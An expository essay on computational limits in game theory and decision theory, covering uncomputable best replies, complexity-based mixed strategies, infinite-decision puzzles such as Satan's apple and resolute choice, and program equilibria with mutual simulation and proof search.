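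This is simpler than the cooperative equilibria that Neyman and others found for larger automata, in which the players must remember a series of random moves. But the result depends on what the modeller charges for. In Rubinstein's model, tit for tat needs two states, one for each move, and a charge for states undermines it. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a modeller can turn any computable strategies into an equilibrium by charging enough for all the alternatives.

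Such an explanation therefore needs independent evidence about the costs. Halpern and Pass propose an experiment in which players see a counter showing how many rounds remain. A change in their behaviour would suggest that remembering the round number is costly for them.

The model also charges players for running a machine but not for finding it, and it assumes they know the charge for every machine. Halpern and Pass note that even estimating the chance that a machine halts within 10,000 steps takes computation, which the model doesn't charge for. They suggest starting each player with a few machines that it understands, one of which "thinks" and may produce further machines to choose from. The model would then include the search for a program, but the player would have to decide when to stop thinking, as in Armstrong's Hell.

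### Best replies that no program can play

A player choosing from a finite set of machines always has a best reply to an opponent's machine, but a player that can use any program may have none, even if it knows the opponent's program exactly.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, began with a gap in the automaton models. For every automaton an opponent might use, some automaton is a best reply, but there may be no automaton that can work out which one it is. A Turing machine can always do this. If players could use Turing machines, perhaps the same kind of machine could both find the best reply and play it. But Nachbar and Zame proved that in many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play. (In a discounted game, later rounds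 count for less.)

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) explains the tool behind this result. Every program is given a number and run with that number as its input. Let A be the set of numbers whose programs halt with output 0, and let B be the set of those whose programs halt with any other output. No program that always halts can output 1 for every number in A and 0 for every number in B. Such a program would halt on its own number, so that number would be in A or B. If it output 1, the number would be in B, so it should have output 0. If it output 0, the number would be in A, so it should have output 1.

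A simplified game shows how an opponent can use these sets. The opponent treats the player's move in round n as a guess about whether n belongs to A or B, and both guesses give the same immediate payoff. The opponent also runs all the programs in parallel, a few more steps each round. If program n eventually halts and the player's guess was wrong, the opponent punishes the player. This strategy is computable because the opponent never has to know in advance whether a program will halt. To avoid all punishment, the player must guess correctly for every number in A and B, which no program can do, although a noncomputable rule can.

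A program can still include a list of correct guesses for the first thousand rounds, or the first million. Discounting makes later punishments count for less, so a long enough list brings the player as close as it likes to the best possible payoff. But for every program, some longer program does better, just as for every number in the 1 − r game, some other number does better.

Removing the limit on program size can't solve the problem, because the unlimited choice of programs causes it. With a limit, a best reply would exist again, though the player might not be able to find it.

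The problem is worse if players care about their long-run average payoff instead of discounting future payoffs. A long list of correct guesses doesn't help then, because no finite number of rounds affects the average. Dargaj and Simonsen report a result by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang that the prisoner's dilemma has a strategy that a program can play quickly, but to which no program can play even an approximately best reply.

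Dargaj and Simonsen also find the exact condition under which, when payoffs are long-run averages, some computable strategy has a best reply but no computable one. The condition is that the player's best possible payoff is higher against one of the opponent's moves than against another. The prisoner's dilemma meets it, because the best reply to cooperation earns 5 and the best reply to defection earns −3. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't, because a player who knows the opponent's move can always win. Against a deterministic program, the player can compute each move in advance and beat it.

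### A sequence too complex to predict

Two players can't both win every round by predicting each other's moves, so two deterministic programs can't be in equilibrium in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The usual solution is to randomise. Hu (2008), in *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, instead has each player use a fixed sequence of moves that is too complex for its opponent to predict.

In Hu's model, two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and only long-run average payoffs matter. Each player can compute everything a Turing machine can, and possibly more. Any extra power works like access to a device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as which programs halt. Each player's strategy is deterministic.

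In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a unit from player 2 if the coins match, and nothing changes hands otherwise. If the players have the same computing power, there is no equilibrium, because each can compute the other's moves and win every round. If player 1 can compute everything that player 2 can and more, then player 1 must match almost every time in any equilibrium. But no such equilibrium exists when both players fix their sequences in advance, because player 1's sequence would have to keep matching if player 2 switched to all heads or to all tails, and no sequence is both almost all heads and almost all tails. According to *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (Hu, 2014), however, an equilibrium in which one player fully exploits the other does exist when the exploiting player's device is sufficiently more complex than the other's.

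Hu assumes "mutual complexity" to obtain an equilibrium with the same average payoffs as the ordinary mixed one. Mutual complexity means that each player can compute a sequence that the other cannot compress. Even using everything they can compute, the opponent needs about T bits to describe the first T terms.

Suppose player 1 uses such a sequence of heads and tails. Player 2 can compute its own plan, so it can pick out the rounds in which it will show heads. If player 1 showed heads in more or less than half of those rounds in the long run, player 2 could use this pattern to shorten the description of player 1's sequence. So the coins match in half of those rounds, and also in half of the rounds in which player 2 shows tails. Player 2 therefore does no better than it would against a fair coin. By the same argument, player 1 is protected if player 2 also uses an incompressible sequence.

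An equilibrium sequence need not look random. Hu shows that matching pennies has an equilibrium sequence in which tails never outnumber heads, whereas a fair coin tossed forever would almost certainly have produced more tails than heads at some stage. So if a player's choices fail a statistical test for randomness, as the tennis serves did, that doesn't prove the player could have done better. Halpern and Pass instead attribute the serves' failure to the cost of randomising well.

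Hu's result requires each player to be able to compute a sequence that no Turing machine can, so it doesn't cover two ordinary computers. It also fails with discounting, whatever the players can compute, because the early rounds then account for almost all of the payoff, and any player can store a finite list of winning moves against a given strategy. Hu accepts that assuming endless repetition and such powerful players limits how far the results apply to the real world.

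A player could get a suitable sequence by tossing a fair coin forever and recording the results, since with probability 1 a given opponent could not compress them. The player would then be deterministic during the game, but only because the randomising was done beforehand. Hu's model replaces the probabilities in the game with a relation between the players' computing powers, but does not explain where a player would get its extra power.

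### Limits that computers could meet

Cryptographers use a weaker kind of unpredictability that ordinary computers may be able to achieve. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string. An observer with limited computing time cannot predict the next bit of the longer string much better than chance. Such generators exist if certain mathematical problems, such as factoring products of large primes, are as hard as most experts believe. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis server who uses a generator to choose left or right, and a receiver whose payoff is reduced by the computation needed to predict the serves. If that reduction outweighs the tiny advantage of predicting, the players are in equilibrium when the server uses the generator and the receiver doesn't try to predict. The server still needs coin tosses to produce the seed, but far fewer than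 one per serve. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, studied a related limit, restricting the amount of randomness in one player's strategy but not restricting the opponent.

*Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) also relies on limited computing time. Each player picks a whole number s and plays with the sth machine on an infinite list of coin-tossing machines that run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). Because the list is infinite, Nash's theorem for finite games doesn't directly guarantee an equilibrium. The aim is to let game theorists analyse a game as if its cryptography were perfect, as long as the players can't tell the difference.

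In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) have each player commit in advance to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, without using coins or uncomputable sequences. A player's computing power determines the length of the repeating part. If both players have the same length in matching pennies, there is no equilibrium, because each could line up its moves with the other's and win every round.

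A small difference in length prevents this. If one player repeats a sequence of two moves and the other a sequence of three, each move in the first sequence meets each move in the second exactly once every six rounds. The average payoff then depends only on how often each player uses each move, as with mixed strategies. A sequence of odd length can't contain equally many heads and tails, so this equilibrium is only approximate, but the error shrinks as the lengths grow. Li and Deng consider players whose lengths are nearly equal and grow without limit. They prove that every finite two-player game has an equilibrium in this limiting sense if and only if the two lengths are equal only finitely many times.

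They describe the absence of an equilibrium as a form of trade between AI agents. This is a loose use of "trade", since the players exchange nothing and fix their sequences before play begins.

The result also requires each player to use its full length. If players may use shorter sequences, matching pennies has no equilibrium. The more powerful player could choose the same length as its opponent and win every round, but the opponent could then win at least half of the rounds by always making the move that does better against the first player's sequence.

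## Whether the agent will stop when it planned to

Li and Deng's players fix their moves before play begins, and an agent that names a number chooses only once, but an agent that waits can choose again every day. On the day it planned to stop, waiting a little longer looks just as good as it did at the start.

### One more day

In Armstrong's Hell and Heaven offer, each day in Hell earns two days in Heaven later, followed by Purgatory forever. A single refusal ends the offers for good. If a day in Hell is worth −1, a day in Heaven 1 and a day in Purgatory 0, an agent that leaves after N days loses N in Hell and gains 2N in Heaven, for a net gain of N. Accepting once more before leaving always adds 1. But an agent that always accepts gets the worst outcome, because it loses 1 every day and never collects the Heaven it has earned.

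Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003; published in *Mind* in 2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell this story about Donald Trump, who accepts every time, although a day in Hell is worthwhile only for someone who will eventually leave. They also describe a bank that repeatedly offers him ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. The bank makes infinitely many of these offers within an hour, at ever shorter intervals. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, but at the end of the hour he has none, because he has burned each note at some point. In both stories, they say, his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

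Looking ahead doesn't tell the agent when to leave, though. Suppose it has spent n days in Hell and trusts itself to choose rationally tomorrow. If it accepts today, it expects at least n + 1, because it could leave with that tomorrow. Leaving now gives it n, so it should accept. The same reasoning works every day, so an agent that always trusts itself this way never leaves, and its trust is misplaced. If it instead expects to accept forever, it should refuse today. But an agent that can refuse for this reason today could presumably do so tomorrow, and then accepting today would be better. A known last offer would remove the difficulty, since the agent could accept every offer and then leave.

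### Counting days and rolling dice

To leave on day N, the agent can run a program that counts the days and halts at N. The counter needs only about log₂ N bits of memory, or 20 bits for a million days, and it is easy to prove that it halts. But the proof applies only to the program as written, so it helps the agent only if the agent can install the program and cannot revise it later. Suppose that on day N the agent reviews the plan, sees that N + 1 would be better and raises the limit by 1. If it does this every time it reaches the limit, the counter and the review together form a program that never halts.

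The agent could instead leave with a fixed chance p after each day in Hell. It then stays 1/p days on average and nets 1/p on average, or 100 if p is 1/100. It leaves almost surely, because its chance of still being in Hell after n days is (1 − p)^n, which approaches 0. The agent doesn't need to remember the date. It could toss seven coins every evening and leave if all land heads, which takes 128 days on average. The length of the stay varies a lot. With p = 1/100, the agent has about an even chance of leaving within 69 days and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying for more than 1,000.

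Lowering p, the agent's daily chance of leaving, always raises the average as long as p stays above zero. But p = 0 is a disaster because the agent never leaves, so there is no best p. The agent may also be tempted to revise p. Suppose it starts with p = 1/100 and halves p every day. Each halving would double its average future stay if it then kept the new p. But because it keeps halving, its chance of ever leaving is less than 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/400 + ..., which is 1/50.

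| Chance of leaving after each day | Chance of ever leaving | Average net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/100 | 1 | 100 |
| Always 1/1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on | 1 | infinite |
| 1/100, then 1/200, then 1/400, and so on | just under 2 per cent | −∞ |
| Always 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The third rule works because the agent's daily chance of leaving shrinks slowly. The probability that the agent is still in Hell after n days is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0, although the average stay is infinite. This rule requires the agent to count the days.

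Random rules also work only if the agent obeys them. Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences* that an agent who decides by chance needs both a suitable device and the willpower to do what it indicates. An agent that rolls dice doesn't have to count the days, but it still has to leave when the roll requires it, even though it would do better to stay another day and roll again. With p = 1/100, ignoring the dice once adds 100 days to its stay on average and 100 to its expected utility.

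### Satan's apple

A refusal in Armstrong's story is final. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which the offers continue whatever the agent does. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which she values more than any amount of apple. In *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, Pruss (2022) calls this perhaps the most vivid of many such paradoxes.

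In Meacham's numerical version of the story, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size. Expulsion lowers her utility by 10. If she takes only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − 1/2^n, which is about 0.999 for ten pieces. If she takes them all, she is expelled and gets 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does about the rest. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without a penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave Eden anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave Eden.

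The argument fails if Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. If there were finitely many combinations, one would be best, and it would include every piece worth taking whatever she did with the others. With infinitely many pieces, no combination is best, so the choices that are right for each piece separately may not be good together. Eve should take a large finite number of pieces.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether and how she can affect her later choices. If she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action, she can resolve at the start to take only the first million pieces, which makes her problem a single choice again. If she can't bind herself but thinks her first choice will set the pattern for all the others, she should refuse the first piece. The troubling case is when she can't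 bind herself and is sure that no choice of hers will influence a later one. She should then take each piece, and so she ends up outside Eden. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her if she is free to change her mind, because the next piece will still be worth taking.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best advice is to take piece 37. Every advisor reasons correctly, but their combined advice gets Eve expelled. They think a single Eve is also perfectly rational, and that she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They reject any special rule that would condemn her series of choices as a whole, because Eve only ever faces one decision at a time and such a rule couldn't influence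 her.

The comparison with the advisors is less persuasive if Eve's choices all come from one mind that reasons the same way each time, because refusing one piece would then be evidence that she will refuse others. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theorists, who judge an act partly by what it indicates, would count this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they count only what an act brings about.

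Binding usually protects people from a change in what they want. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would lure him into danger. Eve needs binding even though she wants the same things throughout, and the binding has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote they credit to Jamie Dreier, Arntzenius and colleagues suppose that an Eve who means to refuse has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. With infinitely many pieces to come, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

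Small lapses have the opposite effect in Armstrong's Hell, where one accidental refusal gets the agent out. The dice are also less useful to Eve. If she rolled for each piece and refused one in a hundred, she would still take infinitely many. She would have to use the dice to choose a stopping point, and then refuse every piece after it.

### Is the decision theory at fault?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to the principle, if a decision theory gives counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to Meacham that this was their position.

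Meacham says an agent might bind itself through an extra option that settles its later behaviour, or through the willpower to carry out its plans. Only the extra option helps an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If the theory requires Eve to take the next piece and she refuses because of her earlier plan, she is no longer following the theory. Similarly, the counting program binds the agent if it controls the later decisions, but not if it only reminds the agent of a resolution.

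An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem from an Eve who can't. Meacham objects that the first Eve's success doesn't excuse the theory for leading the second to ruin. The theory would be excused if no theory could save the second Eve, but Meacham constructs one that can. "Cohesive" decision theory tells the agent to do whatever the best overall strategy prescribes, judged by the agent's initial beliefs and desires. In effect, Eve does what she would have bound herself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier plan.

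This seems a good reply to the claim that Eve's ruin is unavoidable, but the theory doesn't protect her completely. Because Eve has no best strategy, Meacham allows any strategy that comes within a tiny margin of the supremum. As Meacham notes, this permits her to stop at some point but doesn't require her to. Taking one more piece is always part of another acceptable strategy, which is to stop just after that piece. If Eve may pick a new strategy each time, she can take every piece without breaking the rule, so to be safe she has to stay with the strategy she chose.

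### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice supplies this requirement. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even when it later prefers something else, because having adopted the plan is a reason to follow it. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) similarly contrasts treating rules as "real constraints" on choice with treating them as mere maxims, the only role the standard theory allows them. On the standard theory, an agent that planned to leave Hell after 1,000 days can set the plan aside on day 1,000, whereas a resolute agent has to leave.

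The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that McClennen and David Gauthier judge the agent's way of deliberating, not each action separately. In the Hell case, an agent that keeps its plan nets 1,000, while one that reconsiders every evening and always finds another day worthwhile stays forever. Keeping plans is therefore the better way to deliberate, even though staying one more day would be better than leaving on day 1,000.

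Critics of this view often appeal to Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, so drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that you should drink if you did well to adopt the plan to drink, which many people find absurd.

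Like the toxin drinker, an agent that leaves Hell on day 1,000 gives something up to keep a plan whose benefits it already has. But the agent has a better case for being resolute. Someone who gets the million and then doesn't drink has finished with the problem and lost nothing. The agent in Hell still has to leave some day, and if it abandons this plan, it has less reason to expect to keep the next one.

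A more serious difficulty is that a resolute agent is supposed to adopt the best plan, and here there isn't one. Even at the start, leaving after 1,001 days was a better plan than leaving after 1,000. An agent that switches on day 1,000 is therefore correcting its choice by the standard it used all along, rather than giving in to a passing temptation. Michael Bratman, who also defends sticking to plans, holds that an agent should generally avoid changing its plan in ways it will later regret. This counts strongly against postponing forever, but not against postponing once, since an agent that leaves on day 1,000 can see that day 1,001 would have been better.

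Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality makes any demands across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives the name Time-Slice Rationality, after work by Brian Hedden, to the view that all of rationality's fundamental requirements concern how things ought to be at a single time. On this view, a plan made on day 1 can matter on day 1,000 only through what the agent believes, wants or can do on day 1,000. The paper finds compelling reasons on both sides. Arntzenius and colleagues lean towards Time-Slice Rationality. They deny that being unable to bind oneself is a deficiency in rationality, and advise against answering such puzzles by adding special requirements to the meaning of "rationality".

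Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) doubt that the agent needs a plan. They consider someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never prevent the writer from finishing the memo, but too many seconds will. On their view, the writer may rationally do something other than what would be best at that moment, and must do so often enough to finish. The agent in Hell would need to do so only once. This view avoids giving special authority to an arbitrary number, but at some point it is too late to finish the memo, whereas the agent in Hell can still leave with a net gain however long it has stayed, so there is never a day on which it has definitely failed.

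### Estimating one's own self-control

In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Armstrong treats an agent's self-control as a fact the agent has to estimate about itself. Most agents have some self-control, but not perfect self-control, and what matters for them is what happens after a lapse.

Suppose the agent plans to leave after 1,000 days and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding that evening and each later evening it remains. It overstays by a ninth of a day on average and nets about 1,000.11, so its weak will does no harm. Now suppose instead that if it fails on day 1,000, it will keep accepting forever. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of this gives the plan an expected utility of −∞. An agent that can't rule out such a loop should leave immediately, which is one of the policies on Armstrong's list.

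At the opposite extreme, the policy of accepting every offer and waiting for an accidental refusal also relies on very small probabilities. It is safe only if the chance of an accidental refusal doesn't shrink too quickly. If practice at accepting halved that chance every day, the agent would be in the same position as the agent that kept halving p.

When the worst outcome is only finitely bad, an estimate of self-control can give a more moderate answer. With Meacham's numbers, Eve ends up about 10 units worse off if she goes on forever than if she stops after several pieces. The tenth piece is worth 1/1,024 of a unit, so she should refuse it if taking it would raise her chance of never stopping by more than about 1 in 10,000. If this added risk doesn't shrink as fast as the value of the pieces, further pieces eventually aren't worth taking, and an Eve who doubts her self-control can have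 a best place to stop even though the options have no maximum.

The estimate may be wrong, and Armstrong expects the agent to update it over time. But an agent that plans to leave on day 1,000 learns very little about its resolve from the first 999 days, because it would accept on all of them whether or not it will keep its plan. An agent that uses dice can learn more. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure that its dice have a 1/100 chance of coming up "leave" each evening, and 1 per cent sure that they are faulty and will never come up "leave". If they haven't come up "leave" after 1,000 days, it should be more than 99 per cent sure that they are faulty, and it can replace them. But it can work this out only if it has counted the days.

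## Programs and distributions as commitments another player can check

An agent that can hold itself to a plan may gain more if other people know about the plan. If another player's decision depends on what the agent will do, the agent also needs that player to expect it to keep to the plan. A program and a probability distribution give an observer different kinds of evidence about whether the agent will follow through.

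### Credible threats and promises

Suppose a town has only one shop, and a rival is thinking of opening another. If the rival stays away, the shop's owner earns 5 and the rival earns 0. If the rival opens, the owner can share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war, in which each loses 1. The owner threatens a price war. But once the rival has opened, the owner would do better by sharing the market, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat.

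In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten turned this into a formal test. A strategy passes only if every part of it would still be the player's best choice when the time came to carry it out. Promises can also fail the test, as when a player in the prisoner's dilemma promises to cooperate but will still do better by defecting.

A player can make a threat or promise credible by giving up the alternatives in advance. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea that players gain from such commitments to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. One of its examples is a player who sends an agent with an irreversible instruction to make a particular move. If the shop hires a manager whose contract requires a price war, the rival should stay away, provided it knows about the contract. If the contract were secret, it would not deter the rival, and the shop would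 still have to fight.

### What the other player can verify

A player can show its program to an opponent, but no general method can determine from a program's text what the program will do. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will cooperate. Given any Turing machine, we could write a program that runs the machine and then cooperates. This program cooperates exactly when the machine halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

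The theorem rules out only a checker that works for every program. Anyone can see what a one-line program that outputs "cooperate" will do. A player who wants to be believed can write a program that is easy to analyse, and an opponent can refuse to trust any program it can't analyse.

A distribution is harder to check because the opponent normally sees only the moves drawn from it. A single defection, for example, is consistent with a promise to cooperate with probability 0.9. If the player keeps the same probability over repeated play, the opponent needs about 200 rounds to tell 0.9 from 0.8 with roughly a 2 per cent chance of error either way.

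For some distributions, no practical number of rounds is enough to check that an agent is using the one it claims. If an agent using Wei Dai's coin procedure secretly stopped after at most 100 tosses, the mean would be finite instead of infinite, but the number it named would differ only if the first 100 tosses were all heads. An observer would need about 10^30 draws to have a good chance of noticing.

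If the random event is public, the opponent can check a single move. Suppose a player announces that it will defect if a die lands on 6 and cooperate otherwise, and both players watch the roll. If the die shows 3 and the player defects, it has broken its promise. The roll has to come after the opponent has chosen its move, or the opponent could exploit the result.

The player can also write the odds into code that the opponent can read. In the language of Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), a program for the prisoner's dilemma can contain the instruction DO(0.9, 0.1), which means "cooperate with probability 0.9 and defect with probability 0.1". The opponent then knows the distribution before seeing any draw, as long as it trusts the source of randomness. This method works only for distributions that a program can produce.

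### Cooperating with an exact copy

The prisoner's dilemma shows what readable programs can achieve. With the payoffs that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls traditional, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) were the first to show that program games allow cooperation in a single round. Their program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz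 later presented the same program.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. The program always halts, because comparing two finite texts takes finitely many steps. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the program never has to work out what a different program would do.

The threat to defect was already credible, since defecting is the better move whatever the opponent does. The program also makes the promise to cooperate credible, because it will cooperate once it finds an identical text, even though its player would gain 2 if it defected.

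Tennenholtz extends the method to every game with finitely many players and options. The players choose a target strategy for each of them, possibly mixed, and all submit the same program. If every text matches, the program plays its own player's part. If one player's text differs, the other programs play the combination of strategies that minimizes that player's best possible payoff, even if this also hurts the punishers, as in the price war. This minimum is the player's minimax value, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The players can sustain any target that gives each of them at least their minimax value, and no program equilibrium gives anyone less. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that was widely known among them before anyone published it.

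The theorem allows very unequal results. Player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. Player 2 could even cooperate only a third of the time, which leaves player 1 with an average of 1, the same as if both defected. So players who can read each other's programs can cooperate, but the theorem doesn't determine how they will share the gains.

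The players also have to submit exactly the same text. Oesterheld tells Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that an extra space in one program would make both defect. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" in one of them would have the same effect. People who write their programs independently are unlikely to produce identical texts. Looser tests of the text are easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which programs checked their opponents' texts for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

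### Commitments that depend on each other

Kalai and colleagues consider conditional commitments more generally, including newspaper advertisements and instructions to lawyers. Some of these don't determine a result. If two shops each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars, they can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the promises.

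To avoid this, Kalai and colleagues make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting move. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards a tough one. Every combination leads to definite moves, and both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

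The commitment folk theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many options. Players can achieve any average payoffs that the game makes possible, provided each gets at least their minimax value, even though each remains free to play without a commitment. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, it also includes payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their random choices.

For example, suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, neither gets anything. When the players randomise separately and want equal payoffs, their best option is for each to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of about 3.1. If a single coin toss decided which of them fights, each would average 5.

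The players don't need to trust the same coin. Each can commit to a device that contains a 0 or a 1. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 gives way, and if they differ, player 2 fights and player 1 gives way. A player who picks its own number with a fair coin makes the two outcomes equally likely whatever number the other picks, so it can be sure of the odds without checking how the other chose. If a player commits to anything else, the other's device fights, and the player who deviated gets at most 2. This is a simple case of a jointly controlled lottery, the technique the theorem relies on.

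But a random choice sometimes has to stay hidden. In some games, a player can hold its opponent to the minimax value only by mixing two moves evenly. If the player draws one of these moves in advance and stores it in its device, the opponent's device can read it and pick the best reply. As one remedy, Kalai and colleagues mention a device that punishes any opponent whose device responds to the stored move. Tennenholtz's programs avoid the problem because their texts contain only the odds, and the draw comes later.

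### Simulations that end

A more robust program would respond to its opponent's behavior, however the opponent's program is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy its move, but if both players' programs do this, they keep running each other forever, like the earlier programs that outbid each other by adding 1. Tennenholtz prevents such loops by using a language in which every program halts. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows general programs but reduces the players' payoffs according to how long the programs run.

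In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, except that the program copies a move from the simulation instead of from the previous round.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1/10. Each run has a 1 in 10 chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise starts another run. The chain of runs ends with probability 1, after ten runs on average, and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going beyond 100. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so both players always cooperate and get 3. Without the coin, neither program would ever produce a move. The chain would still end if only one player's program used the coin, because every second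 run would have a chance of ending it.

An opponent that always defects gets 5 the tenth of the time that the program cooperates immediately, and 1 otherwise. It averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

An opponent can also defect only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d, since it must start a simulation and see a defection. The simulated run and the real one use separate random draws, so the program sometimes copies a cooperative run when the opponent is really defecting. Averaging over the four possible pairs of moves, the opponent gets

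3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, no value of d raises this above 3, so the opponent can't gain by defecting. If ε is greater than 1/3, the opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. With ε = 0.4, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.02. If we considered only opponents that always defect, we would wrongly conclude that any ε up to 1/2 is safe.

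The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, so ε can be as high as 2/3. The formula covers every opponent that halts, however complicated its text, because the payoffs depend only on the opponent's chance of defecting against this program. An opponent that never halts needs a separate rule, and Oesterheld suggests counting it as a defector.

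### Looking for a proof

A program can also search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each must first find a proof that the other will. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theory can also prove the statement. Here, the statement is that the program cooperates with its copy. If that is provable, the program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theory can prove this from the program's text, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the program cooperates, and both copies find the proof.

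This version of the program might search forever. Limiting it to proofs up to a fixed length ensures that the search ends, and Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if the limit is large enough. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the proof-searching program and his own program cooperate with each other. So two players who know about different methods can still cooperate, which the copy program never allows.

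Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024; AAAI 2025) that proofs may be infeasible if the opponent's program is, say, a large neural network. Running such a program is much easier than proving anything about it.

### More than two players

Simulation is harder with three players. If each run of Oesterheld's program simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 1/10 this is 1.8, so the runs tend to multiply, and the chance that they all finish is 1 in 9.

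Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, itself included, on shorter lists that it makes by removing numbers from the front. Each simulated program has a lower count, so the simulations end. The counts work like rounds of a repeated game. A program with a count of 5 can use the simulated moves at counts 0 to 4 to punish any program that broke the agreement.

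With the shared list, these programs can achieve any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value. They halt with probability 1, but if ε is below 1/2, their average running time is infinite unless they store and reuse results.

Without a shared list, simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he takes 14 and the other two get nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case all three get 9.

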